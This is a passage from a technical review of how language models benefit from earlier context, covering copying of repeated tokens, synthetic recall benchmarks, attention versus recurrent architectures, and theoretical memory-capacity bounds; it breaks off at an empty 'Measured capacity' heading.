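A model can also predict a repeated word without copying it. An article about volcanoes makes "lava" likely whether or not the word has appeared yet. In Lindqvist and Orvieto's data, rare tokens that recurred within 511 tokens but followed a different token had a loss of 4.03 nats, 1.76 nats lower than at their first mention. The topic may have become clearer, or the model may give a higher probability to any word it has seen recently.

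For this small class of tokens, multiplying each group's saving by its size gives about 61,000 nats for second mentions that follow the same token as the first mention, and about 30,000 for those that follow a new one. By this rough estimate, two thirds of the improvement between first and second mentions comes from exact repeated pairs. The true share may be lower, because the calculation assumes the same starting loss of 5.79 for all tokens, while those with the same preceding token may include the later pieces of split words, which are easier to guess even the first time.

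### Cutting and scrambling the context

A more direct test is to change the earlier text and see which predictions get worse. Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away* with an LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network that keeps a fixed-size state. They trained it on newspaper articles and on Wikipedia, then shortened, shuffled or edited the context at test time.

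The model benefited from about 200 tokens of context. Shuffling the words more than 50 tokens back made almost no difference, but replacing them with words from elsewhere did. The model was apparently using the distant text as a rough guide to the topic.

Khandelwal and colleagues then removed only the earlier occurrences of the word to be predicted. On the newspaper text, the results depended on where those occurrences were:

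| Where the word had appeared | Rise in perplexity after removing only that word | Rise after removing all text beyond 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Within the last 50 tokens | almost 9% | about 3.5% |
| Only further back | 2% | 12% |

Words in the lower row would count as repeats under the loosest definition, but most of the help from distant text did not depend on the earlier copy. This could be a limitation of the LSTM. Adding a cache, which looks up earlier words that followed a similar context, helped most with words that had appeared only at a distance. Without the cache, perplexity on these words was 28% higher on the newspaper text and 53% higher on Wikipedia. So the distant copies contained useful information that the LSTM failed to use.

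If the context is altered only at test time, the model may do badly simply because it has never seen scrambled text. *What Context Features Can Transformer Language Models Use?* (2021) avoids this problem by training a separate transformer on each kind of altered context. *Simple Local Attentions Remain Competitive for Long-Context Tasks* (2021) summarises the result as showing that most of the usable information was in local word order and content words, with little in details such as sentence order.

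Sun, Krishna and colleagues (2021) studied transformers that could read about 8,000 tokens in *Do Long-Range Language Models Actually Use Long-Range Context?* They focused on the Routing Transformer, which saves computation by letting each token attend only to a cluster of related tokens. On books published before 1919, the model's overall perplexity stopped improving after about 2,000 tokens of context.

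About 10% of the tokens tested had last appeared more than 2,000 tokens earlier, and perplexity on these kept falling up to 8,000 tokens of context, an improvement the average did not show. Deleting the distant occurrences raised perplexity on these tokens. It had no effect when the word had also appeared within the last 2,000 tokens, so the model seems to have relied on the nearest copy.

This is the source of the common summary that distant context mainly helps with copyable tokens. But Sun and colleagues also found that predictions of tokens absent from the context, about 16% of the sample, kept improving until the context reached about 5,000 tokens. Copying those tokens can't explain this improvement. In one book, the model used a chapter heading 2,300 tokens back to predict the number of the next chapter. When the researchers changed the earlier heading from "Chapter IV" to "Chapter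 V", the loss on the "V" in the next heading rose by more than 10 nats.

Later models did not plateau at 2,000 tokens. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested three models with 6 or 7 billion parameters on six books, repeatedly doubling the context from 2,000 to 64,000 tokens. Average loss fell with each doubling, by a total of 0.09 to 0.11 nats. It fell most on nouns and adjectives, and generally fell more on the first piece of a word than on later pieces.

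They also checked whether the prediction of a token improved more when the added text contained more copies of the five-token sequence ending in it. The rank correlation was between 0.31 and 0.53, so repetition is a factor, but a correlation doesn't measure how much of the improvement repetition explains. Part of the gain may have another source, since Hu and colleagues found that longer contexts made the models more confident even when their top guess was wrong.

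### Tokens that need distant text

Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, reversed the procedure. Instead of choosing a type of token and measuring its gain, they measured every token's gain and kept the large ones. Their long-short difference is

$$\text{LSD}(x_t) = \log P(x_t \mid \text{full context}) - \log P(x_t \mid \text{last } K \text{ tokens})$$

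An LSD of 2 means that the full context made the true token about 7.4 times as likely. LSD has an advantage over the token-loss difference because it compares two predictions of the same token. The token-loss difference compares different tokens, such as the 50th and 500th in a document, and one may be harder to predict for reasons unrelated to the amount of context. Another way to deal with this, described in *Forgetting Transformer* (2025), is to rotate each training text by a random amount so that every position is equally difficult on average.

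Fang and colleagues tested their method on LongEval, where the model has to find a number in a long list. Only the number depends on the list, because the rest of the answer is a fixed phrase. A high LSD combined with a reasonably high probability under the full context identified the answer tokens with 98.2% accuracy. In ordinary government reports, fewer than 10% of tokens had an LSD above 2. Perplexity on tokens selected by these two criteria correlated at −0.96 with scores on LongBench, a set of long-context tasks, while perplexity on all tokens showed almost no correlation.

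*Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) applies a similar test to 10,000 government reports of about 32,000 tokens each. Only 1.42% of tokens were easy to predict with the full report but much harder with only the last 4,096 tokens. Another 25.2% were easy either way and had slightly or substantially lower loss with the shorter context. Hu and colleagues found a similar mix in books, where increasing the context from 2,000 to 4,000 tokens improved between 53% and 55% of predictions and worsened about 44%. The average benefit of longer context is therefore the net effect of many gains and losses.

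The large gains are therefore concentrated on few tokens, as one would expect if copying produced them. But LSD measures only the size of the gain, so it can't distinguish a copied account number from a conclusion the model drew from an earlier chapter. The LongEval answers were all copies because that test has no other kind of answer.

### Easy predictions in rare contexts

Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) came across repetition while studying ambiguity in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*. They mainly found that models have more trouble learning the right probabilities when many different tokens could plausibly come next. To test this on real text, they compared a 1-billion-parameter model with a 13-billion-parameter model from the same family, using the larger model's predictions as a substitute for the true probabilities. They estimated how common each context was by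 counting contexts with similar internal representations.

The small model agreed with the large model almost perfectly in some rare contexts, where one would expect it to do worst. Zucchet and colleagues looked at examples and found repetitive text, such as tables of population statistics and a speech from Shakespeare that mentions Troilus twice. They then checked how often the next token completed a sequence from earlier in the same 512-token text.

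| | Rare contexts where the models agree | All other contexts |
|---|---|---|
| The current token has appeared before | 74% | 47% |
| The next token completes a repeated pair | 61% | 11.2% |
| The next token completes a repeated triple | 33% | 3.4% |

This is good evidence that repetition makes many otherwise unfamiliar passages easy to predict. It doesn't measure how much of the benefit of context comes from copying, because the researchers chose these passages for being easy to predict, and 39% of the predictions in them did not complete a repeated pair.

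The right-hand column also shows how often copying would be a mistake. The current token had appeared before in 47% of cases, but one of its earlier continuations was correct in only 11.2% of all cases, so a model that always copied would have been wrong in the other 36% or so. A model has to determine when to copy and, if there are several earlier occurrences, which one to copy from.

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found evidence of this second judgement in Mistral-7B. Sixteen of its attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, were particularly good at finding an earlier occurrence whose continuation matched the model's next prediction. Rules that used only the text, such as choosing the occurrence preceded by the longest matching phrase, achieved a little over half of the heads' gain. So even when the output is a copy, the model may have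 used other information about the context to choose it.

### What a direct measurement would require

No study published by early December 2026 appears to report what fraction of the loss reduction from context falls on copyable tokens. Şahin and colleagues come closest by computing a version of the token-loss difference only at positions that don't complete a repeated pair, but they don't divide the total benefit between copyable and other tokens.

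The methods already exist. One would run a model twice on the same text, once with the full context and once with only the last *K* tokens, and calculate

$$\text{copyable share} = \frac{\sum_{t \in C} \left(\ell_t^{\text{short}} - \ell_t^{\text{full}}\right)}{\sum_{t} \left(\ell_t^{\text{short}} - \ell_t^{\text{full}}\right)}$$

where $\ell_t$ is the loss on token *t* and *C* contains the tokens that complete a pair found only in the removed text. A pair that also appears in the last *K* tokens would not belong in *C*, since the model could still copy it in the short run. Reporting the result for all repeated pairs and for rare ones would show how much depends on the definition.

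One could test whether copying causes the benefit by keeping the full context and editing it, as Khandelwal and colleagues did. Replacing the earlier copies of a word with a similar word would show how much the model's prediction of that word depends on them. Changing only the token before each copy would test the cue that an induction head uses. As a control, making the same number of edits to unrelated words would measure the harm that editing does by itself.

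The calculation would also need to include the tokens on which copying fails, because counting only the successful copies would overstate what copying contributes. If "Dr" is followed by "Okonkwo" three times and then by "Lee", a tendency to copy raises the loss on "Lee". The result would probably differ between datasets, since rare repeated pairs are much more common in the Pile than in FineWeb-Edu.

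## Synthetic tests of recall and copying

In ordinary text, researchers can only estimate which tokens require recall. In a synthetic task, a program pairs symbols at random, so researchers know that a model can find the answer only in the sequence itself. They can also vary one thing at a time, such as the number of pairs or the distance to the query. The tests take little compute, and designers use them to choose between types of layer before training a language model. However, a model may pass a test by a method that doesn't work on real text.

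### One query at the end

*Using Fast Weights to Attend to the Recent Past* (Ba, Hinton and colleagues, 2016) tested small recurrent networks on strings such as `c9k8j3f1??c`. The correct answer is 9, the digit that followed the first "c". Each letter appears in only one pair, and the query always comes last.

The researchers varied the number of recurrent units to see how much memory each design needed. An LSTM got 61% of answers wrong with 20 units, 2% with 50 and none with 100. A network with *fast weights*, a matrix that it updates at every step much as linear attention does, got 2% wrong with 20 units. The comparison favors the fast-weights network, because its matrix holds 400 numbers in addition to the 20 units.

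Partial scores on this task are hard to interpret. With four pairs, a network that remembered which digits had appeared, but not which letter each went with, could be right about a third of the time by guessing among them. The smallest LSTM was right 39% of the time, only slightly more often.

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used a similar task to design the gated convolution H3. After `a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a`, the model should output `2`. Their sequences had 20 tokens and a vocabulary of ten. They added an induction task, in which a special marker appears twice and the model has to repeat the token that followed it the first time. If `#` is the marker, the answer to `a b c # f g h x y #` is `f`. A model can pass this task by detecting the known marker and storing the next token, without comparing two arbitrary tokens.

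The table shows the accuracy of two-layer models on both tasks and the perplexity of 12-layer language models of the same types on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. S4D and Gated State Spaces are older state space models.

| Model | Induction task, % | Associative recall, % | OpenWebText perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 | – |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 | 24.0 |
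| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 | 21.0 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 | 20.6 |

The two models that solved the tasks were also the better language models, which encouraged people to trust the tests. But S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both tasks despite having worse perplexity.

### Selective copying

The paper that introduced Mamba used a task in which a few tokens appear at random places among filler, as in `· 7 · · 3 · · · 9 ·`, and the model has to output `7 3 9`. In an older version, the tokens always came at the same positions, so a convolution with fixed filters could pass by learning the right delay. With random positions, no fixed delay works, and the model must tell content from filler. The task isolates the ability to choose what to store. It doesn't require lookup, since a model can pass by keeping the non-filler tokens in order.

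The Mamba paper also uses an induction task like that of Fu and colleagues. Mamba, trained on sequences of 256 tokens, still solved the task at about a million tokens. This is a demanding test of how long a model can retain information, but the model only has to retain one token.

### Many queries: MQAR

Gated convolutions such as H3 and Hyena solved single-query recall almost perfectly, yet Arora and colleagues found that an average of 82% of their loss gap on the Pile fell on AR hits. To explain the mismatch, they compared the synthetic task with real text and designed *multi-query associative recall* (MQAR) to resemble real text more closely.

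| | Single-query recall | MQAR |
|---|---|---|
| Queries in each sequence | One | Several |
| Position of the query | Always the end | Varies |
| Vocabulary | Under 50 tokens, fewer than the model's width | 8,192 tokens, more than the model's width |

The width is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. In one sequence, the model might read

`A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?`

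and have to fill the gaps with 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3. The rule is that if the token at position *i* matches an earlier token at position *j*, the correct output is the token at position *j* + 1.

A small vocabulary helps H3 because of how it stores pairs. In Fu and colleagues' example, the pair is "a 3", and one component stores the previous token. A multiplication then writes the 3 to long-term memory only if the previous token was "a", and another multiplication outputs it only when the current token is "a" again. This circuit works for only one key. A layer wider than the vocabulary can in principle give every possible key its own circuit, but 8,192 keys are too many for that.

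A single query at the end makes the task easier for a convolution, because its weights depend only on distance. In a 20-token sequence of pairs, the matching key can be at only about ten distances from the last token. In the MQAR example, the second "A" comes 10 tokens after the first, the second "C" 8 tokens after and the second "B" 16 tokens after. The same fixed filters have to work for all of these distances at different positions, and longer sequences have hundreds of possible distances. Attention compares the tokens themselves, so distance matters much less.

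Arora and colleagues trained two-layer models on sequences of 64 to 512 tokens. The attention models solved the task at every length with a width of 64. The gated-convolution models reached 90% accuracy only when their width was at least the sequence length.

MQAR is still much simpler than recall in real text. In the version that Lindqvist and Orvieto used, every key in a sequence is different and scoring covers only the queries, so a model never has to decide when to copy or from where, as it must in real text. Each query also exactly matches its key. Their version is easier than some others because it reserves half the vocabulary for keys and half for values, so a token's identity reveals its role. In other versions, any token can play either role, so scores from different papers are not directly comparable.

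MQAR also doesn't test whether a model can replace outdated information, because each key keeps its value. *Naju* (Lim and Yoon, 2026) measured retention and overwriting separately on sequences of 2,048 tokens, four times the training length. GLA scored 7% on recalling scattered pairs but 88% on a task that required overwriting, so a test of retention alone would miss what it does well. xLSTM, a modern relative of the LSTM, scored 100% on recall and 73% on overwriting.

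### Copying strings and looking up numbers

Jelassi and colleagues tested the simplest form of copying. The model reads a string of random letters followed by a marker, then repeats the string. For example, after `k d x a m |`, it should produce `k d x a m`. The researchers mainly varied the length of the string, and counted an answer as correct only if every letter was right.

"Repeat After Me: Transformers are Better than State Space Models at Copying" compared transformers with a Mamba model, each with about 160 million parameters. The transformers learned to copy strings of up to 300 letters from about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba needed. When the models were trained on strings of up to 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer than that. A transformer in which some heads could see only the most recent tokens copied 1,000 letters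 almost perfectly.

A model can copy without lookup if its memory holds the whole string in order. To find out whether the transformer used lookup, Jelassi and colleagues put a repeated sequence of letters in each string, usually with a different letter after each occurrence. Accuracy fell when the repeated sequence had five or more letters, but not when it had four or fewer. The transformer was apparently finding its place in the string by matching about the last five letters. Matching only the last letter would not be enough, because each letter appears about 11 times in a random string of 300.

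Another experiment tested storage separately from matching. The model had to find a short sequence, the query, in a string and output what came next. The query could come last, as in `q f x d m b | x d`, or first, as in `x d | q f x d m b`. The answer starts with "m" in both cases, but when the query comes first, the model can discard everything that doesn't match as it reads. After training on strings of up to 30 tokens, Mamba and an LSTM did badly on longer strings when the query came last and perfectly when it came first. They could evidently do the matching but had trouble storing the string before seeing the query.

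The next tests used language models trained on ordinary text from the Pile. These were Pythia transformers and Mamba models with about 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity than Pythia at the same size. Yet the smallest Pythia was far better than the largest Mamba at repeating a passage of web text that had already appeared twice in the prompt. Shuffling the words made the passages harder to compress and hurt Mamba more than Pythia. On the shuffled text, the largest Mamba copied no 300-token passage correctly.

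For a more practical test, they put a phone book in the prompt, with lines such as "John Powell: 609-323-7777", and asked for one person's number. This is single-query recall again, but with a large vocabulary and answers several tokens long. They varied the number of entries, and with 70 or more, the smallest Pythia model beat the largest Mamba model. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the largest Pythia and Mamba models did about equally well on short paragraphs, and Mamba fell behind on longer ones, though they used only 50 questions at each length.

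### Learning rate, width and depth

A low score on a synthetic task may mean that the model can't represent a solution, or only that training didn't find one. In *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models*, Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025) carried out more than 3,000 training runs to separate these explanations. They mainly varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

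Attention solved MQAR over a wide range of learning rates. Mamba and Hyena scored close to zero at most rates and close to 100% at a few. Arora and colleagues had tried four learning rates for each architecture, so they could have missed the ones that worked. With a finer search, Mamba solved MQAR on sequences much longer than its width. Hyena also improved, but narrow Hyena models still did much worse than attention.

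The shape of the model mattered as well. On Jelassi and colleagues' string-copying task, adding layers to Mamba barely helped, while widening it to the same number of parameters solved the task:

| Model | Layers | Width | Parameters | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 12 | 1,024 | 150 million | 100% |
| Mamba | 12 | 1,024 | 80 million | 0% |
| Mamba | 24 | 1,024 | 150 million | 16% |
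| Mamba | 12 | 1,408 | 150 million | 100% |

Transformers showed the opposite pattern on MQAR. Even the narrowest two-layer transformers solved it, but one-layer transformers recalled about one pair per sequence, however wide they were. A well-tuned one-layer Mamba could solve the task, so a comparison that fixes the number of layers can favour either architecture, depending on the number chosen.

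Okpekpe and Orvieto conclude that the architectures differ mainly in how easily they learn, not in what they can express. This conclusion is too strong, since a fixed-size memory can hold only a limited amount and tuning did not close Hyena's gap. But their results show that failure after a coarse learning-rate search is weak evidence of a limit on what an architecture can do. Sensitivity to the learning rate is also a practical drawback, because repeating a large language-model run at dozens of rates is too expensive.

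### Small memories and short convolutions

Modern recurrent layers combine several components, and comparing whole architectures can't show which component produces recall. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (Boesch and Wee, 2026) switches components on and off while keeping the state fixed at 1,024 numbers. Its one-layer models have about 29,000 parameters, which is tiny even for synthetic tests.

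One component was a short convolution, which mixes each token with the three before it. Associative recall requires a model to store a value together with the key just before it, and the convolution combines the two without adding to the state. The table gives accuracy on sequences with 32 key-value pairs, measured before the learning rate was tuned for each model.

| Layer | Without short convolution | With short convolution |
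|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 52% | 98% |
| Mamba-2 | 15% | 59% |
| RWKV-7 | 65% | 99% |
| RWKV-7 without its overwriting term | 39% | 96% |

The convolution made a bigger difference than the rule for updating the memory. RWKV-7's overwriting term, which removes old values much as DeltaNet does, added 26 percentage points without the convolution but only 3 with it. Researchers who compare a bare DeltaNet layer with a complete Mamba layer could therefore mistake the effect of the convolution for a difference in memory.

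In their main comparisons, Boesch and Wee checked that the models were looking values up by reassigning the values to different keys and counting how often a trained model still gave the old answer. A model that uses the key-value pairs in its input should almost never give the old answer.

The result depends partly on tuning. A better learning rate raised Gated DeltaNet without the convolution from 52% to 87%, but Mamba-2 without it never got above 17%. But Okpekpe and Orvieto found that the original Mamba scored 98% without its convolution and 99% with it. The two groups tested different versions of Mamba, and Boesch and Wee tried only three learning rates, so it is unclear how much Mamba depends on the convolution. Both groups' results show that tests on small models can mislead unless researchers tune each variant.

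When Boesch and Wee increased the width from 32 to 128, every recurrent design solved every setting of their recall task. Modern designs differed only when the state was small compared with the number of pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models have a state of 131,072 numbers in each layer, 128 times as many as the models in the table, so a ranking from such a small test may not apply to them.

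Boesch and Wee also found a failure that had nothing to do with the number of pairs. They put four pairs at the start of a sequence, followed by distracting tokens and a single query. Recurrent designs that could handle 32 pairs in the other task fell to chance, about 2%, even in sequences of 64 tokens, while a two-layer attention model got everything right. When the researchers varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training, the same recurrent architecture went from 2% to 100%, so its memory had already been large enough. With this schedule, 7 out of 10 runs learned the task, compared with 1 out of 10 without it.

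### Recall from real documents

A suite of six benchmarks tests recall on real documents. In SWDE and FDA, the model extracts a named attribute from a web page or a regulatory document, for example by continuing "director:". SQuAD, TriviaQA, Natural Questions and DROP provide a passage and a statement to complete, such as "The singer who played the Goblin King Jareth in the film 'Labyrinth' was". These tasks also require the model to understand the question, and it may have learned some of the answers during training.

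Lindqvist and Orvieto ran the suite on the 340-million-parameter models from their loss comparison. They then replaced each prompt with an exact cue, the four words that came just before the answer in the document, such as "Goblin King (played by". The table shows accuracy in per cent for softmax attention and KDA, the best linear model overall.

| Benchmark | Length, tokens | Softmax, usual prompt | KDA, usual prompt | Softmax, exact cue | KDA, exact cue |
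|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 306 | 28.4 | 34.8 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| DROP | 309 | 19.1 | 21.6 | 67.7 | 57.1 |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 50.2 | 49.6 | 84.0 | 70.3 |
| SWDE | 1,302 | 53.7 | 29.4 | 65.8 | 36.7 |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 19.4 | 14.8 | 48.9 | 18.8 |
| FDA | 2,271 | 50.5 | 12.6 | 69.5 | 14.3 |

With the usual prompts, KDA matched or beat softmax attention on the three benchmarks with short passages. With exact cues, softmax attention led on all six benchmarks, by 10 to 14 percentage points on the short passages and 29 to 55 on the longer documents. This fits the token-level losses, where the linear models were weakest on exact repeats from far back in the context.

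To rule out memorised answers, Lindqvist and Orvieto replaced every occurrence of the answer in each passage with an unrelated phrase of similar length, such as "Syrup Check" for "David Bowie", and measured how often the models gave the replacement. On 1,190 edited TriviaQA passages, softmax attention did so 16.4% of the time with the usual prompt and 73.8% with the exact cue. KDA's scores were 14.4% and 60.3%, so the gap between the architectures was 2 points with the usual prompt and 13.5 with the exact cue.

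With the usual prompt, KDA still gave the original answer 14.6% of the time, although the passage no longer contained it. It gave that answer about as often (15.1%) with no passage, so these answers probably came from training. The edited test also has a weakness, because a model might find "Syrup Check" in the passage but reject it as an implausible name for a singer. Even so, the large effect of the cue suggests that ordinary question answering can hide a real difference in recall.

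### How well synthetic scores predict performance on real text

Developers still rely on synthetic recall tests. For example, *Kalman Linear Attention* (Shaj, Barker and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a new layer on synthetic recall as well as common-sense questions. The broad prediction that attention does better than fixed-state models has held up on MQAR and string copying, and also on AR hits, phone books and long documents.

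Synthetic scores are a much poorer guide to which fixed-state model is best. Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, using the same state size as one layer of their language models. The table compares these results with two measures of recall in the language models: the extra loss on AR hits relative to softmax attention, and the average accuracy on SWDE and FDA with the usual prompts.

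| Model | Random tokens copied correctly | Extra loss on AR hits, nats | Accuracy on SWDE and FDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 90.4% | 0.18 | 14.7% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 88.0% | 0.14 | 14.9% |
| GLA | 66.8% | 0.22 | 12.2% |
| KDA | 48.5% | 0.12 | 21.0% |

KDA was the worst at synthetic copying and the best at recall in real text. The comparison covers only four designs, with one copying run each, but it is a reason not to choose an architecture by its synthetic score. Synthetic and real-text results did agree for Lim and Yoon's Naju, which beat both versions of Mamba on MQAR and had a lower perplexity than Mamba-2 on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles (26.2 compared with 28.3). Naju differs from Mamba in several ways, though, so better recall may not be the reason for its lower perplexity.

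Training probably explains much of the mismatch. Recall helps a model predict every scored token in a synthetic test, but few tokens in ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto's pretrained DeltaNet model had 20 layers, each with room for thousands of associations. When a 2,048-token passage appeared twice in a row, the model correctly predicted only 56% of the tokens in the second copy, even though it was given the correct preceding tokens at every step. A model with softmax attention predicted 95.4%. DeltaNet could predict about 50% of such tokens without having seen the passage before, so the first copy helped very little.

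## Theory and measurement of memory capacity

Lindqvist and Orvieto's pretrained DeltaNet gained very little from a passage it had just processed. Either its memory was too small for the passage, or it had not learned to use that memory during training. Mathematical bounds show that any fixed-size memory must fail on a long enough text, but measurement is needed to decide between the two explanations for texts of a few thousand tokens.

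### The counting argument

Suppose a context contains *n* keys, each paired with one of *V* possible values. There are $V^n$ ways to assign the values. A model that can answer a query about any key must end up in a different state after each of them, because two assignments that led to the same state would get the same answers. A memory of *B* bits has $2^B$ states, so the model needs

$$B \ge n \log_2 V$$

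With $V$ = 4,096 possible values, each pair takes 12 bits, and 1,000 pairs take 12,000 bits. A model with a fixed memory of $B$ bits must start making mistakes once the number of pairs *n* exceeds $B / \log_2 V$, however well it was trained. Extra parameters don't help, because they are the same for every context. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) makes a related point about models that run the same block repeatedly on a small state, where more iterations add computation but almost no storage.

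Attention meets the requirement because its memory grows with each token. A standard attention layer of width 1,024 stores 2,048 numbers per token, half for the key and half for the value. Each linear-attention layer in Lindqvist and Orvieto's language models has the same width but a fixed state of 131,072 numbers. The standard layer stores that many after 64 tokens and about 8.4 million after 4,096 tokens.

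*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* proves a lower bound on the memory needed for multi-query associative recall (MQAR). Any recurrent model that solves the task on sequences of length *N* needs Ω(*N*) bits of state, so the required state grows at least in proportion to *N*. The proof assumes that the numbers in the state are bounded. Without some such limit, a single number with endless digits could encode the whole text.

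Jelassi and colleagues proved a bound for copying that also covers models that succeed only some of the time. After reading a string, a fixed-state model is in one of $|S|$ possible states, and from each state it produces one output. It can therefore copy at most $|S|$ different strings correctly. If the string consists of *L* random tokens from an alphabet of *D*, there are $D^L$ equally likely strings, so

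$$P(\text{error}) \ge 1 - \frac{|S|}{D^L}$$

A model whose memory is more than one bit short of $L \log_2 D$ fails more than half the time.

Real models fail well before they reach this bound. A string of 300 random letters contains about 1,410 bits, which would fit in 45 numbers of 32 bits each. Jelassi and colleagues point out that 1,000 such numbers could hold 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. Yet their Mamba models failed on much shorter strings, and the large pretrained ones could not repeat web passages that they had enough bits to store.

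### Finding a token with attention

Attention keeps every token, so theorists ask how large a network must be to find the right one. Arora and colleagues proved that attention can solve MQAR with a constant number of layers and $O(c^2)$ parameters, where *c* is the vocabulary size, regardless of sequence length. The computation grows with sequence length *N* as $O(Nc^2 + N^2c)$, where the $N^2$ comes from comparing every token with every other.

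Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies strings. At each step, it combines the last *n* tokens into a single code, finds the same code in the original string, and outputs the token that came next. This can only fail if some sequence of *n* tokens occurs twice. In a random string of $L$ tokens drawn from an alphabet of size $D$, the probability of such a repeat is below $L^2 D^{-n}$. For 300 letters, the bound is about 20% when *n* is 4 and 0.8% when *n* is 5, which agrees well with their finding that a trained transformer matched about the last five letters.

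The width this transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the string's length, because matching one more token divides the error bound by *D*. Its memory still grows in proportion to the length, which is close to the minimum for any model by the counting argument.

One layer of attention is much less capable. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, consider a task in which the model must output, at each position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token. They prove that a one-layer transformer can solve it only if

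$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

where *h* is the number of heads, *m* the width, *p* the number of bits of precision and *n* the length of the sequence. With two layers, *h* and *m* can stay constant while *p* grows with log *n*.

The proof turns the task into a game. Alice has a list of *k* bits, and Bob has a position in the list. Alice sends Bob one message, and he must then name the bit at his position. Because she doesn't know the position, her message needs at least *k* bits. The players write a sequence together, alternating Bob's symbols with Alice's bits. Bob writes "?" just before the bit he wants and 0 everywhere else, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is `0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?`. The correct output at the end is 0, the bit that followed the earlier "?".

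If a one-layer transformer could solve the task, Alice could use it to give Bob the answer with a short message. An attention head outputs a weighted average over positions, and in a single layer each position's key and value depend only on its own token and place. Alice can therefore compute her share of the average without knowing what Bob wrote. She sends him that share and its total weight for every head, which takes roughly *hmp* bits in total. Bob then adds his own share and computes the answer. Since no message shorter than *k* bits can work, *hmp* must grow at least in proportion to *k*.

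In the "Tim Rice" example, the key for "Rice" in a one-layer model has no information about the preceding "Tim", so a head cannot search for the token that came after "Tim". A two-layer model can use its first layer to add the identity of the previous token to each position. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also enough to match the last *k* tokens, for any *k*, whereas an earlier construction needed three.

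This lower bound is loose too. A layer with eight heads, a width of 1,024 and 16-bit numbers has an *hmp* of 131,072, so the theorem does not rule out a one-layer solution for sequences of a few thousand tokens. But Okpekpe and Orvieto's one-layer transformers recalled only about one pair per sequence, regardless of their width.

The proof also doesn't apply to layers with a short convolution, whose keys already carry the previous token. Lindqvist and Orvieto note that the convolution lets a single linear-attention layer perform recall, even though it has much less memory than an attention layer.

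### Gated convolutions

Arora and colleagues prove that a gated convolution can solve MQAR with $\tilde{O}(N \log c)$ parameters, a similar amount of computation and $\tilde{O}(1)$ layers, where the tilde hides factors that grow like powers of a logarithm. This is an upper bound on the size required, so a smaller model might also solve the task. The paper's introduction cites the theorem to support the claim that width must grow with sequence length, but the evidence for that claim comes from the paper's experiments with two-layer models.

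The follow-up paper gives a lower bound on depth. If the filters don't depend on the input and each token has a binary code of $d = \log_2 c$ digits, a gated convolution needs on the order of log(2*d*) layers. For a vocabulary of 8,192, *d* is 13, so the bound is only a few layers. The bound also depends on the compact code, and trained models usually represent tokens with many more than *d* numbers.

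### How a fixed state stores pairs

The counting argument sets a minimum for any memory, but it doesn't predict how much a state updated by simple additions and multiplications can hold. In *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026) calculated that capacity for a simplified one-layer Mamba with no gating, decay or nonlinear functions, which amounts to linear attention after a short convolution. They describe the way it stores pairs as a form of hashing, which files items under short codes.

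The model gives each key a code of *N* numbers and each value a code of *D* numbers, with *N* and *D* much smaller than the vocabulary. As in linear attention, it adds the product of the two codes to its state, here *N* by *D*, and answers a query for key *m* by multiplying the state by that key's code:

$$\text{output} = v_m (k_m \cdot k_m) + \sum_{n \ne m} v_n (k_n \cdot k_m)$$

The codes have a length of about 1, so the first term is close to the correct value. The sum is interference from the other pairs. It would be zero if all the key codes were at right angles to each other, but at most *N* of them can be. Many more codes can be nearly at right angles, with typical overlaps of about $1/\sqrt{N}$ for keys and $1/\sqrt{D}$ for values.

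The model then scores every token in the vocabulary against the output. The correct token scores about 1. Each wrong pair adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{ND}$ to the scores, sometimes positive and sometimes negative, so that *F* pairs together produce an error of about $\sqrt{F/ND}$. The correct token has to beat the luckiest of *V* noisy scores, which is typically $\sqrt{2 \ln V}$ times the size of this error. The probability of a correct answer is therefore roughly

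$$p \approx \Phi\left(\sqrt{\frac{ND}{F}} - \sqrt{2 \ln V}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

To keep this probability high, the state must grow in proportion to *F* log *V*. Koren and colleagues also prove that any fixed-state model with *S* numbers of *b* bits each needs $S\,b = \Omega(F \log V)$ to recall reliably. For numbers of a given precision, hashing therefore scales optimally, although its constant factor may be much worse than the best possible. The first estimate assumes that the errors mostly cancel. To guarantee a correct answer even if they all point the same way, *ND* would have to grow with the square of *F* log *V*.

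Koren and colleagues then looked for this mechanism in trained models. When they multiplied the state of a trained simplified model back through its embeddings, they recovered a recognisable table of the pairs in the context. Accuracy followed the predicted curve across many combinations of *N* and *D*, and it did so in the full Mamba too once they fitted a constant that made its capacity somewhat larger. In simplified models with several layers, accuracy depended on the number of layers multiplied by *N*, so the layers' memory could be combined. They reported the best of several training runs for each setting because they wanted to know whether a solution existed, not how often training would find it.

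### Measured capacity

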